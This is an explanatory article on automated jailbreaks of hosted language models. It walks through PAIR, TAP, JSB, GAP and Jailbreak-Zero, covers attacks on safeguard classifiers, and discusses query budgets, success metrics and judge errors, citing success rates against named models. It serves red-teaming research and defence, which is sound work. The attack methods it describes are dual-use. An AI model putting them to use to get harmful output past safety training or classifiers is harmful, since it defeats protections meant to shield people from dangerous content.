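# Automated jailbreaks that need only queries to the target model

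## What is a query-only jailbreak, and what does it require?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies it as an attack by the model's user, who aims to get around a restriction such as a refusal. People can write jailbreaks by hand, but this is slow, and researchers have automated the process. In an automated jailbreak, a program searches for a prompt that works by generating and testing candidates until one succeeds or it reaches a set limit.

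In a query-only jailbreak, the attacker sends prompts directly to the target model and learns only from what it returns. Many leading models are hosted, which means that users can reach them only through a provider's app or programming interface (API), and the weights, the numbers set during training, stay on the provider's servers. The older way to attack a hosted model uses a stand-in, which query-only jailbreaks don't need. The attacker computes a prompt on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and hopes that it also works on the hosted one.

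NIST lists open-weight models as a feasible route for attacks on closed systems, which is one argument for caution about releasing weights. But if queries alone suffice, withholding weights does not prevent the attack. Comparing the two routes then requires knowing how many queries the attacker needs, how often the attack succeeds, and whether the provider notices in time.

### What stands between a request and a harmful answer

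The first barrier to a jailbreak is the model's own training to decline harmful requests, which developers add after the model has learned to predict text. Traditional refusal training teaches it either to answer a request in full or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed how brittle the result can be. They gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister. This sensitivity to wording matters because a jailbreak search works by varying the wording of a request.

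For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training method it calls safe-completion, which focuses more on the answer than on the apparent intent of the question. During reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on scores for its responses, each response receives a reward r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A response with s = 0 gets no reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still get a substantial one. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found better safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. In their controlled comparison, safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same. The prompts were not generated by a search against the tested model, so these results are weak evidence about automated attacks.

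Some weaknesses are hard to remove through training. NIST describes inputs that the model can easily understand but that are unlike the examples used in its safety training, and prompts that make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe.

Providers therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that check the traffic and block anything that looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its design after testers broke an earlier version, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Testers scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless material, or had the model reply in coded language that looked innocent to the response classifier, which couldn't see the prompt. The newer exchange classifier checks the response against its prompt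 while the model is still writing. To save money, a cheap first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive second stage.

The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, human testers found no universal jailbreak (one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain) that drew highly detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

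Setting a classifier's threshold to block more attacks also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this trade-off when it set a wide "safety margin" for its Claude Fable 5 model. The company combines the classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. According to Anthropic's help pages, classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, and when they block one, a less capable model may visibly answer instead. This tells the user that a check has fired, which is enough information for some attacks.

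### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much they need to know about the model. The table runs from the most access to the least.

| What the attacker obtains | Usual label | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | White-box | Gradient-based search, such as GCG |
| Logprobs | Gray-box | Search guided by token probabilities |
| Text of the response | Black-box | Rewriting by another model (PAIR), tree search (TAP), repeated random variation (Best-of-N) |
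| Only whether a safeguard blocked the exchange | Black-box | Boundary Point Jailbreaking |

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses them to build a string of characters that the attacker appends to a harmful request. Only the provider can do this on a hosted model. In a transfer attack, the attacker therefore needs full access to some other model, but only needs to send the finished prompt to the target, the model under attack.

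Some APIs return logprobs, the log-probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens (the word fragments from which it builds text). With logprobs, an attacker can see that a new prompt has made a compliant opening more likely even though the model still refuses, so a failed attempt can help the attacker choose the next one. The text of a reply gives a coarser signal, but many methods require nothing more. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, needs only the ability to send a prompt and read a sampled reply. The paper defines the attacker's problem without reference to the target's weights, as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a response that the target generates at random from P.

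The least informative signal an attacker can get is a single bit per query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents an attack on safeguard classifiers in which the attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged the exchange. The attacker does not see the classifier's score, which would show how close a prompt came to passing.

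The labels in the middle column are less exact than the levels. NIST applies "gray-box" to many kinds of partial knowledge, including knowledge of a model's architecture but not its weights. The survey *SoK* (2025) uses the word for limited signals such as logprobs. An attack guided by logprobs from a hosted model's API still counts as query-only here, because all its information comes from the target's output.

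### A surrogate model is not an attacker model

Two kinds of helper model appear in this research, and both are often open-weight, which makes them easy to confuse.

A surrogate model is one the attacker uses in place of the target to compute or rank prompts. The method works only to the extent that the two models share a weakness. A hybrid attack also queries the target, using the surrogate to choose which prompts to send.

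An attacker model receives the harmful goal, often with earlier attempts and the target's replies, and writes the next prompt. The attack computes no gradients on this model, which need not resemble the target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates prompts written by an adversarial language model from those optimised on a surrogate's gradients. NIST notes that attacks combining an attacker model, a target and a judge need only query access to each.

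Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral, an open-weight model, to write PAIR's prompts. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) later ran the same method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, writing the prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks, including one in which the target rewrote the prompts itself. A practical way to tell whether a helper model is an attacker model or a surrogate is to imagine swapping it for a different model of equal skill. The helper is an attacker model if the attack should work about as well after the swap, and a surrogate if the attack depends on the helper reacting as the target would.

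Open-weight models can still be convenient for writing attack prompts. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) chose the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B partly because proprietary models' safety filters could interfere with that task. Their attacks used Qwen to write the prompts and needed no surrogate model.

### Counting calls and successes

A target call is one response generated by the target, whether it refuses or complies. The count by He and colleagues includes blocked responses and the exploratory calls that some methods make before the main search. An API request that returns five independent responses counts as five calls. The query budget, B, is the maximum number of target calls an attack may make for one harmful request. PAIR's original experiments ran 30 parallel conversations of at most three rounds each, for a budget of 90 calls.

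Calls to the target should be counted separately because they are the part of the attack that the target's provider can see. Repeated hostile queries run into rate limits and can lead to warnings or a suspended account. A transfer attack runs its search on the attacker's own computers, where the provider can't see it. Calls to an attacker model also take time and money, but they don't expose the target to more queries, so He and colleagues record them separately. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) instead includes attacker-model calls in its "query budget" and averages over successful jailbreaks only, so its figures can't be compared directly with a cap on target calls.

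The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds, although some studies count individual attempts. ASR@B is the share that succeed within B target calls:

ASR@B = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where n is the number of harmful requests, and sᵢ is 1 if any of the first B responses to request i succeeds and 0 if none does. Suppose an attacker tries three requests. The first succeeds at call 2, the second at call 15 and the third never.

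| Request | Within 1 call | Within 10 calls | Within 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ASR@B** | **0** | **1/3** | **2/3** |

The columns use the same attack and model and differ only in budget. With B = 20 and a stop at the first success, the attacker makes 2 + 15 + 20 = 37 calls. Only two of the 37 responses (about 5%) are harmful, yet the ASR is 67%, so the ASR can be high even when the model refuses nearly every time.

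In the simplest case, Nguyen and colleagues assume that every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, so the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without rewording them. No requests succeeded with one response each, but half succeeded with 100 responses each, according to the study's Qwen3-based judge, though the responses included incoherent and unrelated text.

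All of these figures depend on the judge, the model or person who decides whether a response fulfils the harmful request. The crudest automatic judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without them as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with requests translated into languages with little training data. This kind of judge counted 96.0% of the cases as successes, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were put the rate at 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 final responses that the researchers examined, the target model had merely translated the request back into English.

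Better judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 prompt-response pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% of them. Llama Guard, the open-weight classifier they chose for their experiments, wrongly passed 7% of the failures and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so it could make an attack success rate too high or too low. False passes matter more as the number of queries grows, because one is enough to count a request as jailbroken. If each of 20 failed responses had an independent 7% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 77% of the time. The true figure should be lower because plain refusals are less likely to be wrongly passed, but attacks that use many queries still need a more accurate judge.

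Judge errors can also bias comparisons between query-only and transfer attacks. Gradient-based search usually produces suffixes of meaningless characters, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that these may confuse a model into giving rambling answers that common judges mistake for compliance. Some of the success credited to such suffixes may therefore come from judge errors.

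## How does an attacker model improve a prompt from the target's replies?

After a refusal, a person might work out what triggered it, reword the request and try again. PAIR, which Chao and colleagues first released in October 2023, automates this process with an attacker model that does the rewording. Researchers have since changed the attacker model, the feedback it gets and the way the search branches, but many attacks still follow this basic loop.

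### The PAIR loop

Before the first round, the program gives the attacker model instructions that state the harmful goal, describe broad approaches such as role-play and emotional appeals, and include examples. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a short assessment of what went wrong so far, followed by a new prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt.
3. A judge scores the prompt and answer together. In the paper's first version the judge was GPT-4, which gave a score from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak.
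4. If the attempt succeeded, the search stops. Otherwise the program adds the prompt, the answer and the score to the attacker model's conversation history, and the next round begins.

Only the attacker model has a record of earlier rounds. Each prompt goes to the target in a new conversation, so the target's context doesn't include the similar requests it has just refused.

In Chao and colleagues' tests against PaLM-2, a Google model of the time, the written assessment in step 1 raised the share of requests jailbroken from 56% to 72%. Removing the examples from the instructions lowered the success rate only slightly, to 70%, but increased the average number of calls per successful attack from 14.6 to 21.3.

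The best attacker model was Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, which reached the 72% figure. GPT-3.5 reached 58%, despite doing better on standard benchmarks. One explanation the researchers offered is that Vicuna had weaker safety training and was more likely to write manipulative prompts.

### Streams and depth

PAIR runs several of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. The attacker model samples its text at random, so streams with the same goal still diverge. N streams of at most K rounds each can make at most N × K calls to the target. The first version of the PAIR paper used 20 streams of 3 rounds, which allows 60 calls, and the July 2024 revision used 30 streams of 3 rounds, which allows 90. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used fewer but longer streams, with 8 streams of 12 rounds allowing 96 calls.

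More streams give the attack more fresh starts, while more rounds per stream give it more chances to learn from replies. Chao and colleagues tried 1 to 8 rounds per stream on 30 requests to GPT-3.5. Jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second prompt of a stream, and further rounds added less and less. Beyond 50 rounds the results got worse, possibly because the attacker model was repeating itself. Franco saw a similar pattern on Claude models in 2026, where most successes came within one or two refinements. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from trying many openings than from long chains of correction.

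### Results in 2023 and 2024

The first version of the paper reports results for PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on all 50 against Vicuna and on 60% against GPT-3.5. Results for four other targets are below, with the revised version's figures for comparison.

| Target | First version, up to 60 calls | Average calls per successful request | Revised version, up to 90 calls |
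|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 10% | 33.8 | 4% |
| Claude 1 | 6% | 28.0 | 3% |
| Claude 2 | 6% | 17.7 | 0% |

The two versions used different requests, attacker models and judges, so the lower figures in the last column don't mean the targets had become safer. Google's models were the easiest hosted targets in both versions, at 72% for PaLM-2 and 73% for Gemini.

PAIR rarely jailbroke Llama 2 or the Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute Llama 2's resistance to its extensive safety training against readable, persuasive prompts. GCG, the gradient-based search, succeeded against Llama 2 on 54% of the same requests. GCG needs the model's weights, so nobody could run the same comparison on Claude.

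### What "twenty queries" leaves out

The "twenty queries" in the paper's title describes successful requests only. The average of 16.6 calls for GPT-4 leaves out the 38% of requests on which the attack used up its budget and failed. If a is the ASR, q the average number of calls on successful requests and B the query budget, then the average number of target calls per success, counting the failures, is

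q + B × (1 − a) / a

Including the calls used on failed requests, an attack on GPT-4 takes 16.6 + 60 × 0.38 / 0.62, or about 53 calls per success. An attack on Claude 2 takes about 958, although its published average of 17.7 is almost the same as GPT-4's 16.6. The Claude 2 average covers only the three requests that succeeded, and the other 47 would have used 60 calls each.

The figure also excludes calls to the attacker model and the judge. Each round calls the attacker, the target and the judge once each, so a budget of 60 target calls can mean 180 calls in total.

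Chao and colleagues presented PAIR as far more efficient than GCG, for which they counted 256,000 queries per request in the first version of their paper and 5,120 in the revised one. But the query counts for PAIR and GCG are not directly comparable, because GCG's queries run on a downloaded model, where the provider can't see them, while PAIR sends dozens of prompts to the target itself.

### A diagnosis in place of a score

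The attacker model can learn little from a single score about what to change. A flat refusal and a willing but useless answer can both score low, although the refusal calls for a new approach and the useless answer for a more precise question. The score can also be wrong. Franco had a panel of five models recheck the responses that PAIR's own judge had marked as successes on Claude Opus 4.8, and the panel confirmed only 15.5% of them. PAIR stops at the first apparent success, so a false one can end the search with most of the budget unused.

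In October 2026, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, replaced the single score with a diagnosis in several parts. Their method, JSB, uses an evaluation model called Jev, which writes no text and instead returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. In one call, Jev assesses four things about a response:

- its stance, from seven options that include refusing, complying, doing some of both, and answering a harmless question instead
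- its relevance to the harmful goal
- how specific and usable it is
- how much of the request it completes

The search needs one number to rank attempts, so JSB multiplies two of these measures:

m = P × S

The score is P × S, where P is the probability that the response complies at least in part and S is its specificity from 0 to 1. A response that almost certainly complies (P = 0.9) but is vague (S = 0.2) scores 0.18, while a more hesitant but more specific response (P = 0.6, S = 0.7) scores 0.42.

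JSB runs six streams, each with its own current strategy, and uses the diagnosis to choose what each stream does next. If the score is higher than the stream's previous best and the response engages with the request, the attacker model keeps its strategy and tries to improve the response's specificity or completeness, whichever is lower. Otherwise, the stream switches to a strategy it hasn't tried. A stream that has run out of strategies restarts from the best conversation found in any of the six.

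Tan and colleagues compared JSB with PAIR and with TAP, which extends PAIR into a tree search, using 100 AdvBench requests and the same attacker model throughout. With a budget of 10 target calls, the success rates were:

| Target | PAIR | TAP | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, average | 58.8% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | 66% |
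| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | 19% |

The researchers also varied the budget from 5 to 40 calls. On the open-weight models, JSB improved little after 10 calls and reached a success rate of 86.8% at 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target, its success rate rose from 14% at 5 calls to 31% at 40, compared with 25% for TAP at 40. That difference is six requests out of 100 and could be chance, although JSB came first in all 13 combinations of target and request set tested at 10 calls. All three hosted targets were small, cheap models rather than their developers' flagships.

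It is less clear that the diagnosis itself caused the improvement, because JSB also adds a library of strategies and rules for switching between them. Some evidence suggests that better judging alone helps little. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and judges of varying ability. Better judges were more accurate at picking the most promising prompt, but the share of requests with at least one success in 25 calls stayed almost constant. Those judges all returned a single score, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from more detailed feedback.

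JSB also depended less on the attacker model. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the older and weaker Vicuna-13B, the success rate against one open-weight target fell from 76% to 32% for TAP and from 57% to 37% for PAIR, but only from 86% to 78% for JSB.

The same evaluator can serve as a defence. When used to filter that target's responses, Jev cut the success rate of every attack to 4% or less. This was an easy test, because the researchers applied the filter to finished attacks and did not let the search adapt to it.

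### The capability gap

The drop with Vicuna raises the question of how capable an attacker model needs to be. Panfilov and colleagues studied this with more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals, so that unwillingness to attack would not be mistaken for inability. The 29 targets included hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every target received an extra instruction to behave safely. The researchers ran up to four attacks with each pair, including PAIR and TAP, with about 25 target calls for each of 50 harmful requests, and kept the best result.

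They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. An attacker model's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Success against a target declined slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then fell quickly once the target was ahead. Attacking ability correlated more strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. The researchers suggested that persuasion may explain this, but the correlation alone can't establish it.

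To describe the relationship, they converted both scores and success rates to logits, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where percentages bunch together. The capability gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the success rate. The median line across targets was

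logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the predicted ASR is 31%. For an attacker that scores 60% on the test, the predicted ASR is about 65% against a target that scores 40%, 8% against one that scores 80%, and 2% against one that scores 90%.

If this holds, an attacker of fixed ability will do worse against each stronger generation of targets. Panfilov and colleagues applied the forecast to human testers, whom they represented by a score of 89.8%. On the median line, such a tester would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model and on about 11% against a model that scores 95%. The forecast also implies that a hosted model that stays the same becomes easier to break as better open-weight attacker models appear.

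The three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3 model were much more robust than their scores implied, and the researchers left these four older models out of the median line. They suspected that the cause was unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

### How the forecast has held up

The results on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1-mini provide a rough test of the capability study's median line. Tan and colleagues used Mixtral as their attacker model, and it scored only 40% in that study. On the median line, PAIR's 2% success on Haiku 5.5 implies a target that scores about 80%, which is plausible for a recent model. But JSB's 31% success at 40 calls implies a target no more capable than Mixtral. On GPT-4.1-mini, the line fails even for PAIR, whose 39% success implies a target that scores about 35%. That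 is below Mixtral's score, although GPT-4.1-mini is newer and much stronger.

Some of this mismatch comes from the set-up, because the targets in the capability study had the extra safety instruction and the harmful requests were different. The difference in budget should have had the opposite effect, since PAIR had only 10 calls on GPT-4.1-mini, against 25 in the study behind the forecast. Panfilov and colleagues also expected new attacks to shift the curve. They found that stronger methods could overcome a larger gap, and JSB seems to be an example.

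Differences between targets are harder to predict from capability. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR against a wide range of models and scored each one's resistance out of 100. Among four leading hosted models of about the same generation, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored higher than all four, at 98. General capability can't explain that order, so each developer's safety training and filters must account for much of it.

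The newest targets resist PAIR well, as the forecast suggests. With a 2025 open-weight attacker model, Franco recorded success rates of 7.66% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.70% on Claude Fable 5, the second from a partial run. Anthropic improved both the models' capabilities and their safeguards, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the resistance.

The choice of benchmark causes another problem for forecasts about stronger models. On the logit scale, the step from 90% to 95% is as large as the step from 50% to 68%, so when targets score near 100%, small differences in their scores produce large differences in the predicted success rate.

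### Attackers trained for the task

The forecast also assumes that a general test is a fair measure of attacking ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledged that this might not hold for a model trained specifically to write jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more detailed tests of such training. The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, built one version with an untrained attacker model and another with a trained one.

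The best-known results come from the untrained version. The attacker model, the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, writes 1,000 prompts for each harmful request, with no feedback between them. Two small open-weight models answer each prompt five times, and a judge counts the harmful answers. Only the 30 prompts with the highest counts go to the target. On 200 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, at least one of the 30 prompts succeeded for 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

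This attack is a hybrid rather than query-only, because surrogate models choose the prompts. It also doesn't learn from the target's replies, since all 30 prompts are written before the first call to the target. Hu and colleagues argue that writing many prompts at once works better than refining a few. With the same number of attacker-model calls, their method reached 98.0% on GPT-4o and 92.0% on Claude 3.5, against 56.5% and 28.0% for PAIR. This comparison doesn't count the surrogates' responses. PAIR also had no surrogates to screen its prompts, so the advantage may come from screening as much as from writing many prompts at once.

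The attacker model's ability mattered more than its instructions. When the researchers gave Gemma the instructions from PAIR, the success rate against Claude 3.5 hardly changed, at 96.5%. When they replaced Gemma with Vicuna-13B, the rate fell to 30.5% against Claude 3.5, but only to 82.0% against GPT-4o, the easier target.

The attack's success rate varied widely across newer reasoning models. It was 95.5% on GPT-oss 20B and 87.5% on GPT-oss 120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI, and 56.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-5, it was 14% at the minimal reasoning setting, 23% at the low setting and zero at the medium setting. At the medium setting, the API rejected most of the prompts with an error before the model produced any answer. Hu and colleagues suspected a separate safeguard, so the zero is weak evidence about the effect of the model's own training.

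In the trained version, the attacker model learns from pairs of its own prompts, one that worked well and one that worked badly, and becomes more likely to write prompts like the first. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B as the target and worked from 14 written safety policies instead of a list of requests. A prompt counted as successful only if all five sampled responses broke the policy. Averaged across policies, 21.1% of prompts succeeded before training and between 48.4% and 56.2% after, depending on how much the training also rewarded variety and natural wording. These rates aren't comparable to the 99.5% and 96.0% above, which count requests with up to 30 tries each rather than individual prompts.

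The attacker model was trained on successful examples for only nine of the policies, but it also improved on the other five. This suggests that it learned approaches that work for different kinds of harm. Training on too many examples per policy weakened this effect, apparently because the model began to specialise in those nine.

In the version they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Hu and colleagues also emphasize how well the attack survives further safety training. They trained the target to refuse the successful prompts, retrained the attacker model against the updated target, and repeated the cycle. The trained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% and then to 39.4%, while the untrained attacker's fell from 21.1% to 13.7%.

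This kind of training takes far more target calls than PAIR does. To find its examples, the program generated 20,000 prompts per policy and collected five responses to each, for a total of 100,000 responses per policy. An attacker can do this unobserved on a downloaded model such as Llama 3.1. On a hosted model, those calls would pass through the provider's systems, and the attacker might have to repeat much of the work after an update. Panfilov and colleagues point to earlier studies in which attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones.

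## What does tree search add?

A PAIR stream follows one line of attack for its few rounds, even if it starts badly. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) turned the stream into a tree in *Tree of Attacks*. Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), tries several continuations of each attempt and drops those that look unpromising.

### How TAP works

The root of the tree is the harmful request with an empty history. Every other node holds one prompt and the history of its branch. TAP keeps PAIR's attacker model, and its judge, called the evaluator, also checks the prompts. Each round has four steps:

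1. For every surviving node, the attacker model reads the history and writes b new prompts.
2. The evaluator checks whether each new prompt still asks for the same information as the original request. The program deletes those that don't, before the target sees them.
3. The target answers each remaining prompt and the evaluator scores the answers out of 10, as in PAIR. A 10 ends the search.
4. If more than w nodes remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores.

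The search has three settings: the branching factor b, the width w and the depth d. It stops after d rounds if nothing has worked. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, a standard technique that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. A single PAIR stream is the special case of TAP with b = 1 and no pruning.

### Counting the calls

Suppose that b = 3, w = 4 and d = 3, the settings that Franco used on Claude models in 2026. If the off-topic filter removes nothing and no prompt succeeds, the search grows as follows:

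| Round | Nodes expanded | Target calls | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | search ends |
| **Total** | | **24** | |

In general, the maximum number of target calls is

b × [min(1, w) + min(b, w) + min(b², w) + … + min(bᵈ⁻¹, w)]

The width limit in step 4 reduces the number of calls in later rounds. Without it, the third round would need 27 calls instead of 12, bringing the total to 39. The reduction grows quickly with depth. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, which allows 340 calls with the limit and about 1.4 million without it.

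The off-topic filter in step 2 saves calls to the target but needs an extra call to the evaluator for each prompt. If it rejects one of the first three prompts in the example, the search makes at most 2 + 6 + 12 = 20 calls to the target. The filter also keeps off-topic prompts out of the history. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the attacker model was more likely to drift off topic when its previous prompt had already done so.

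In the TAP experiments, the filter seems to have removed most of what the attacker model wrote. Against Llama 2, TAP failed on 96% of requests but averaged 66.4 calls, far below the 340 that a failed search could have used.

The three settings don't fully determine the maximum number of queries to the target, because implementations differ. For example, the testing toolkit panda_guard also cuts the tree to width w before it queries the target. In the worked example, this lowers the maximum from 24 queries to 3 + 4 + 4 = 11.

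### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Mehrotra and colleagues presented TAP at NeurIPS 2024. They compared it with PAIR on 50 AdvBench requests, against target models that are all old now. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator.

| Target | TAP success | TAP average calls | PAIR success | PAIR average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
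| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B (open-weight) | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

These averages include failed requests, unlike those in the PAIR paper, so dividing the average by the success rate gives the number of calls per success. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP made about 27 calls per success and PAIR about 107. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on many more requests than PAIR but needed almost as many calls per success, 194 compared with 229.

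For these figures, GPT-4 both guided the search and judged the final results, and it counted 13% of failures as successes. The researchers therefore also graded the answers by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. By this grading, TAP still led on every hosted target, but its lead on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 40 percentage points to 18 (76% against 58%).

When the researchers put an output filter, Llama Guard, between GPT-4 Turbo and the attacker, TAP's success rate fell only from 84% to 80%, although the average number of calls rose to 33.9.

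TAP's lead over PAIR is much smaller on newer targets. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) ran both methods with a limited number of queries on 200 HarmBench requests. Across six hosted models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, TAP's average success rate was 18.2% and PAIR's was 12.8%. On OpenAI's o3-mini, PAIR did better, at 11.5% against 6.5%.

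### The tree, the pruning or more attempts?

Mehrotra and colleagues tested two reduced versions of TAP on GPT-4 Turbo, one without branching and one without the off-topic filter. PAIR has neither feature, so its result completes the comparison:

| | No branching | Branching |
|---|---|---|
| **No off-topic filter** | 44%, 47.1 calls (PAIR) | 72%, 55.4 calls |
| **Off-topic filter** | 48%, 33.1 calls | 84%, 22.5 calls (TAP) |

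Branching accounts for most of the gain in success, adding 28 percentage points without the filter and 36 with it. The filter mainly saved calls, cutting the average number in the branching version from 55.4 to 22.5. It also raised that version's success rate by 12 points, but that is only six requests out of 50 and could be chance. If the effect is real, it is probably because off-topic prompts had been taking up places in the ten-node tree.

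Without branching, TAP follows a single chain of prompts, so the researchers ran this version 40 times per request and counted a success if any run succeeded. It made more calls than full TAP but succeeded on far fewer requests, which suggests that TAP's advantage doesn't come simply from trying more often.

However, this control is weaker than it looks, because most of its chains must have ended almost at once. The overall average was 33.1 calls, so failed requests used at most about 64 calls each, or fewer than two per chain. Perhaps the chains ended early because a chain has nothing to continue from when the filter deletes its only prompt. TAP therefore beat many short, filtered attempts, but the experiment doesn't show how it would compare with 40 full-length ones.

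Extra attempts probably explain part of TAP's lead over PAIR on Claude 3 Opus. PAIR could make at most 60 calls per request, while TAP averaged 116. With both methods limited to 100 calls, He and colleagues measured a smaller lead across five targets, 70.3% for TAP against 60.8% for PAIR.

No ablation removes the score-based selection in step 4, but that selection may not matter much. With b = 4 and w = 10, the tree can't exceed its maximum width before the end of the second round, so the program discards nothing on score until then. By that point a search may have made 20 calls, which is close to the average for GPT-4 Turbo, so many successes probably came before any selection on score. This fits the early successes that Franco saw on Claude models.

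In another experiment, the researchers let the evaluator return only "success" or "failure", so all failed prompts tied and step 4 had to choose among them arbitrarily. TAP's success rate was 86%, against 84% with the ten-point scale, and the number of calls hardly changed. This also suggests that having several different branches matters more than picking the best ones. PAIR's parallel streams were also meant to provide variety, but Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of them opened with nearly identical strategies. They suspected this was because every stream starts from the same history.

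TAP needs an evaluator that can recognise success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the weaker evaluator wrongly marked attempts as successful and ended the average search after 4.4 calls. The attacker model's instructions mattered much less. TAP still reached 82%, at an average of 35.0 calls, when the detailed examples were removed from them.

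### Sharing what a branch has learned

In TAP, a branch can't use what worked in another, and each new harmful request starts a new tree. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (GAP; Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) removes both limits by storing successful lines of attack from every branch and every earlier request, and showing the attacker model the most effective ones whenever it writes a new prompt.

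Averaged over GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models, GAP succeeded on 94.7% of requests with an average of 10.8 calls, while TAP succeeded on 82.7% with 19.1 calls. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker model. GAP needed fewer calls partly because it attacked many requests in sequence and reused what it learned from earlier ones, so the reduction would be smaller for someone with a single request.

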